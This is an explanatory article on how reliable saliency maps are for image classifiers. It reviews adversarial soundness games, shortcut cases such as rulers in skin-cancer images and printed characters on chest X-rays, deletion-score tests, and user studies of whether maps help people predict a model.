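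*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial datasets built from logical rules, where the answer is known, and also found omissions: every method missed relevant information in some of the datasets. In simple cases, the inputs that certain methods marked were usually relevant. The paper found more encoding on more complex rules and concludes that this lowers trust in all the methods.

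### Adding an opponent

A stricter version of soundness uses an adversary to search for misleading evidence. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a program called Merlin selects features of an image to help a classifier, Arthur, find the correct class. Another program, Morgana, selects features to make Arthur choose a wrong class. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies the image correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the probability that, given Morgana's features, Arthur either classifies the image correctly or answers "Don't know!"

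This removes the reward for not trying, provided that Morgana is a strong opponent. It also makes it harder for Merlin and Arthur to agree on a meaningless code, such as the one-pixel code that L2X developed, because Morgana could use the same code to deceive Arthur. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) discusses requiring commercial classifiers to work this way, so that others can examine the exchanged features for sensitive properties. But the guarantee covers only classifiers built for the game, so a user can't rely on it to find out what an ordinary network used.

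A game can produce high scores even when the features used are uninformative. Suppose there are 100 dog photographs and 100 cat photographs. Each dog photograph contains one small mark of its own, and a single cat photograph contains all 100 marks. Every mark appears in one dog photograph and one cat photograph, so on its own it gives no information about the class. Yet Merlin can use the marks to identify every dog, while Morgana can use them to deceive Arthur on only one cat in a hundred.

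*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the game to encoded concepts, acknowledges that uninformative features can pass this way when they are distributed unevenly among the images, and that nobody can search exhaustively for the best possible Morgana when the data have many dimensions. In practice, a high soundness score therefore means that the opponents people tried failed, and a better search might find one that succeeds. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend their own scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a saliency method is safe for high-risk use.

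## What happens when saliency maps are used to judge a model

Carter and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was accurate on benchmark images but relied on the rulers in some of them. Dermatologists had included a ruler in the picture when they already suspected cancer, so rulers predicted the label without being a sign of disease. A saliency map that marked the ruler would have made this fault easy to see.

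Other maps are harder to interpret because a user can't tell by looking whether a pattern reflects what the classifier uses or comes from the attribution method. Scattered specks may be an artefact of the method, or the classifier may depend on them. If a map neatly covers the mole, the classifier may be using the mole, or the method may tend to produce compact, object-shaped regions whatever the classifier uses.

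### Should a method aim for maps that make sense to people?

Carter and colleagues argue against attribution methods that favour maps matching human expectations. A few meaningless-looking pixels can be enough for a correct prediction, so a network may rely on nothing else, and a faithful method would have to show them. A method that favours what people expect could lead users to think that such a network works as intended, when it is the kind that most needs checking.

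*GLIMPSE* (2025), which produces saliency maps for models that answer questions about images, gives a milder example. A model correctly answered a question about a picture of a sports court, but its map marked the court's surface and lines, whereas people had looked at the players. The lines are reasonable evidence for the answer, so the map isn't wrong just because it agrees poorly with human attention. The paper also warns that good agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

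*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by the group behind I-GOS, argues for constraining the search for a saliency map. Like Fong and Vedaldi, the group wants to explain what a network does with ordinary photographs, not how it responds to artefacts that an unconstrained search can create. On this view, the constraints are meant to keep the altered image close to a natural one, whether or not the resulting map looks appealing.

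Some constraints do both. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, extended I-GOS to search for a mask that does well on insertion as well as deletion. They also made the smoothness penalty depend on the photograph:

BTV = Σ_u exp(−(∇I(u))² / σ²) · |∇M(u)|^β

Here ∇I(u) is the change in the image at pixel u, ∇M(u) is the change in the mask, and σ and β are settings. In a plain sky, ∇I is zero, so a change in the mask incurs the full penalty. At an edge where ∇I is 2σ, the exponential is exp(−4), or 0.018, so the penalty for the same change is less than 2% as large. This discourages scattered masks, but it also pulls the mask's boundary towards outlines in the photograph. If the map follows the outline of a bird, the penalty is partly responsible, so the match is weak evidence that the network used the bird's shape.

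The two sides partly object to different things. The penalty in iGOS++ doesn't favour any particular object, so the map could still mark a ruler. But the penalty makes a map of isolated specks unlikely even when the network relies on them, which is the case that worries Carter and colleagues.

The I-GOS group also tested how often a small part of an image is enough for a prediction. They divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 grids and searched for sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. For about 80% of the images, a fifth of the area or less was enough. This makes compact maps a reasonable default, but they searched only whole patches, and a region can be sufficient without being what the network used, as the search for arbitrary labels showed.

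A saliency map can suggest which features a network relies on, but without a further test it can't show that the network uses the right evidence, and more maps are unlikely to settle the question. Researchers can test the suggestion by changing those features in the input or the training data, preferably without using the mask that highlighted them.

### Printed characters on chest X-rays

*CovidAID* (2020) trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and used saliency maps for something close to certifying it. The maps were made with RISE, from 1,000 randomly masked copies of each X-ray. They were meant as an additional check to rule out overfitting and confirm that the network attended to features a radiologist would consider right. Maps alone are not enough for this, because each one covers a single patient and a network may use a shortcut for only some patients.

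The I-GOS group found such a shortcut in another COVID-19 classifier, trained on more than 10,000 images. The iGOS++ maps sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the X-ray. Grad-CAM's coarser maps highlighted only the chest area, so a user relying on them could easily have missed the problem.

The group then tested the suggestion by giving the network an image with the printed character and only a blurry chest, and the network still predicted COVID-19. They also removed the characters from the data and report that this significantly improved how well the classifiers generalised, but give no accuracy figures.

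The test with the blurry chest shows that a character could be enough for the prediction, but the image was unusual. A blurry chest without the character and healthy patients' X-rays with the character added would have been useful controls. The data clean-up is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the network's response to a masked image.

Despite this success, iGOS++ may still miss some shortcuts. According to XAITK's documentation page *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, it shares I-GOS's weakness on wrong or very uncertain predictions.

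### Colours, hockey players and retinal lesions

In the FGVis paper, Wagner and colleagues also followed a map with a separate intervention. They swapped the colour channels in photographs of school buses, minivans and ImageNet's other classes. In 80 classes, the swap changed the label of at least three quarters of the correctly classified photographs. It changed the label of every redbone, a reddish-brown dog, but of no zebra. These tests used no masks, so mask artefacts couldn't affect the results, although a photograph with swapped colours is also an unusual input.

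The same paper reports another bias with less support. For hockey pucks and ping-pong balls, the maps also marked the players, and the search could not change the network's prediction without deleting some of the players' pixels. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to associate the objects with players. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the search that produced the maps. Photographs of a puck on empty ice would test it separately.

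Wagner and colleagues used experts' markings of lesions as an independent check on their eye-disease classifier. They trained the network on 80% of 88,702 retinal photographs, with one label per image and no information about where the lesions were. In the 89 photographs used for the comparison, a pixel counted as part of a lesion if at least three of the four experts agreed.

Under the 25% overlap rule, FGVis found each type of lesion in at least 88% of the images that contained it. It did worst on small red dots. A supervised method for detecting red lesions had found these in 96.4% of images, but it did not have to show where they were.

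The network wasn't trained on lesion outlines, so this agreement suggests that it learned to use lesions. But these figures measure sensitivity, which doesn't count false alarms. The maps also marked parts of the optic disc and blood vessels, which the experts had not marked. Wagner and colleagues point out that changes there can also be signs of the disease. They may be right, but we can't tell from the experts' markings whether the network used those areas or the saliency method marked them in error. Replacing the marked lesions with healthy-looking tissue and running the network again would test its reliance on lesions more directly.

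### Breast scans with plausible maps

In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues used seven attribution methods to compare saliency maps with the network's behaviour. Their data contained 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. For one malignant case, all the maps made specifically for the "malignant" class highlighted the lesion, so a clinician might have accepted any of them.

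The deletion test separated the methods much more clearly. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout shared the best score, 0.336, while Grad-SAM scored 0.412 and HiResCAM 0.417. Methods with similarly plausible maps can therefore score quite differently, but these scores are averages over the test scans, so they don't show which map of that one lesion was the most faithful.

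Poolpol and colleagues also tested whether some methods scored better because they explain a particular class. They averaged these methods' maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order, and Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened to 0.409. Two attention-based methods that never use the class scored 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the apparent difference between families of methods may therefore come from class information.

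This study's checks, the random order and the change of replacement method, test how well a map describes the network. They can't show that the network uses medically sound evidence. The network's accuracy was only 57%, so even a perfectly faithful map might often show bad reasons for a prediction. Poolpol and colleagues didn't measure overlap with lesions or test the maps with clinicians, and they warn against treating clinical plausibility as faithfulness.

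### Detecting AI-generated photographs

Sometimes researchers find the most serious fault without a saliency map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, where customers can use such photographs to support refund claims. On held-out images, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999 (1 is perfect). But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same test, so the conversion had not simply destroyed the evidence that the images were generated.

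The first repair converted only the generated images before training. The new detector learned to recognise traces of that conversion instead, and gave generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. Giving both classes the same final conversion worked much better, and the final detector scored 0.892 on files in their original formats. Compression affects the whole photograph, so even an accurate map of important regions might not have revealed this fault.

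They then tested 17 maps by blurring the highest-ranked regions and comparing the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. Two of the 17 were controls that did not depend on the detector: a blob at the centre and a map of the image's edges. With the detector from the first repair, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one. With the selected detector, 12 of the 17 maps beat it on photographs with local edits and 8 on fully generated ones. Neither control beat the random map on either set.

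The table shows some results for the selected detector. The last column gives average precision over pixels, a measure of how well a map picks out the edited region. Region ensemble and pool decomposition are the researchers' own methods.

| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated photographs | Match with edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
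| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition | +0.045 | +0.052 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Central blob | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

The central blob matched the edited regions about as well as the best method, although it contains no information about the detector. Pool decomposition matched them worse than a random map, but it passed the blurring test on both sets of images. Ranking the maps by how well they matched the edits would therefore put the blob far above pool decomposition.

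Passing the blurring test is also limited evidence. The comparison used only blur, and with the earlier detector, the region-based methods had done better than the others when the fill-in was blur but worse when it was the mean colour. There were only 60 generated photographs. Kuturin and colleagues offer the region ensemble as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation of the detector's decision, and they didn't test whether it would help a human moderator.

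### Do maps help people predict a model?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people learn how a model behaves. In each of three rounds, participants saw five example images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups also saw saliency maps with the examples, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map couldn't give away the answer. One group saw control maps of visually striking areas, made without the model.

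The study recruited 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening, about 30 for each type of map in each of three tasks. In the husky and wolf task, the model relied on the background because the researchers had biased its training data. The leaf task used two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third task used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confused. In the two animal tasks, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help.

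The usefulness score is people's accuracy at predicting the model's output after training with maps, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. After the first session on huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group scored 77.6% and the group without maps scored 55.7%, for a usefulness score of 77.6/55.7 = 1.39. The scores in the table combine all three sessions.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
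|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding window | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, the sliding window and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements on huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves. No method helped with foxes.

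Colin and colleagues found only a weak relation between deletion scores and usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The relation may be negative, but six methods and three tasks are too few to be sure. The study also doesn't show whether the deletion score measures faithfulness badly or whether a map can be faithful to one image without teaching people a general rule. Either way, the results don't support using deletion scores to choose maps for users.

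Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. They measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method. This fits their explanation, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, including the model and the images.

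Asking people whether they trust a model is easier than testing whether they can predict its output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings don't show whether the trust is deserved. In many of its user studies, the I-GOS group found that simple heat maps increased people's trust without improving their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

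One of these studies used images that the network could classify correctly from any of several regions. Participants had to predict what the network would do when part of the image was hidden. Neither Grad-CAM nor I-GOS maps made a significant difference. Accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with diagrams that showed several sufficient regions and how the network's confidence changed when patches were removed, though participants took 70% longer. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the diagrams showed the effects of hiding patches, which is close to what participants had to predict.
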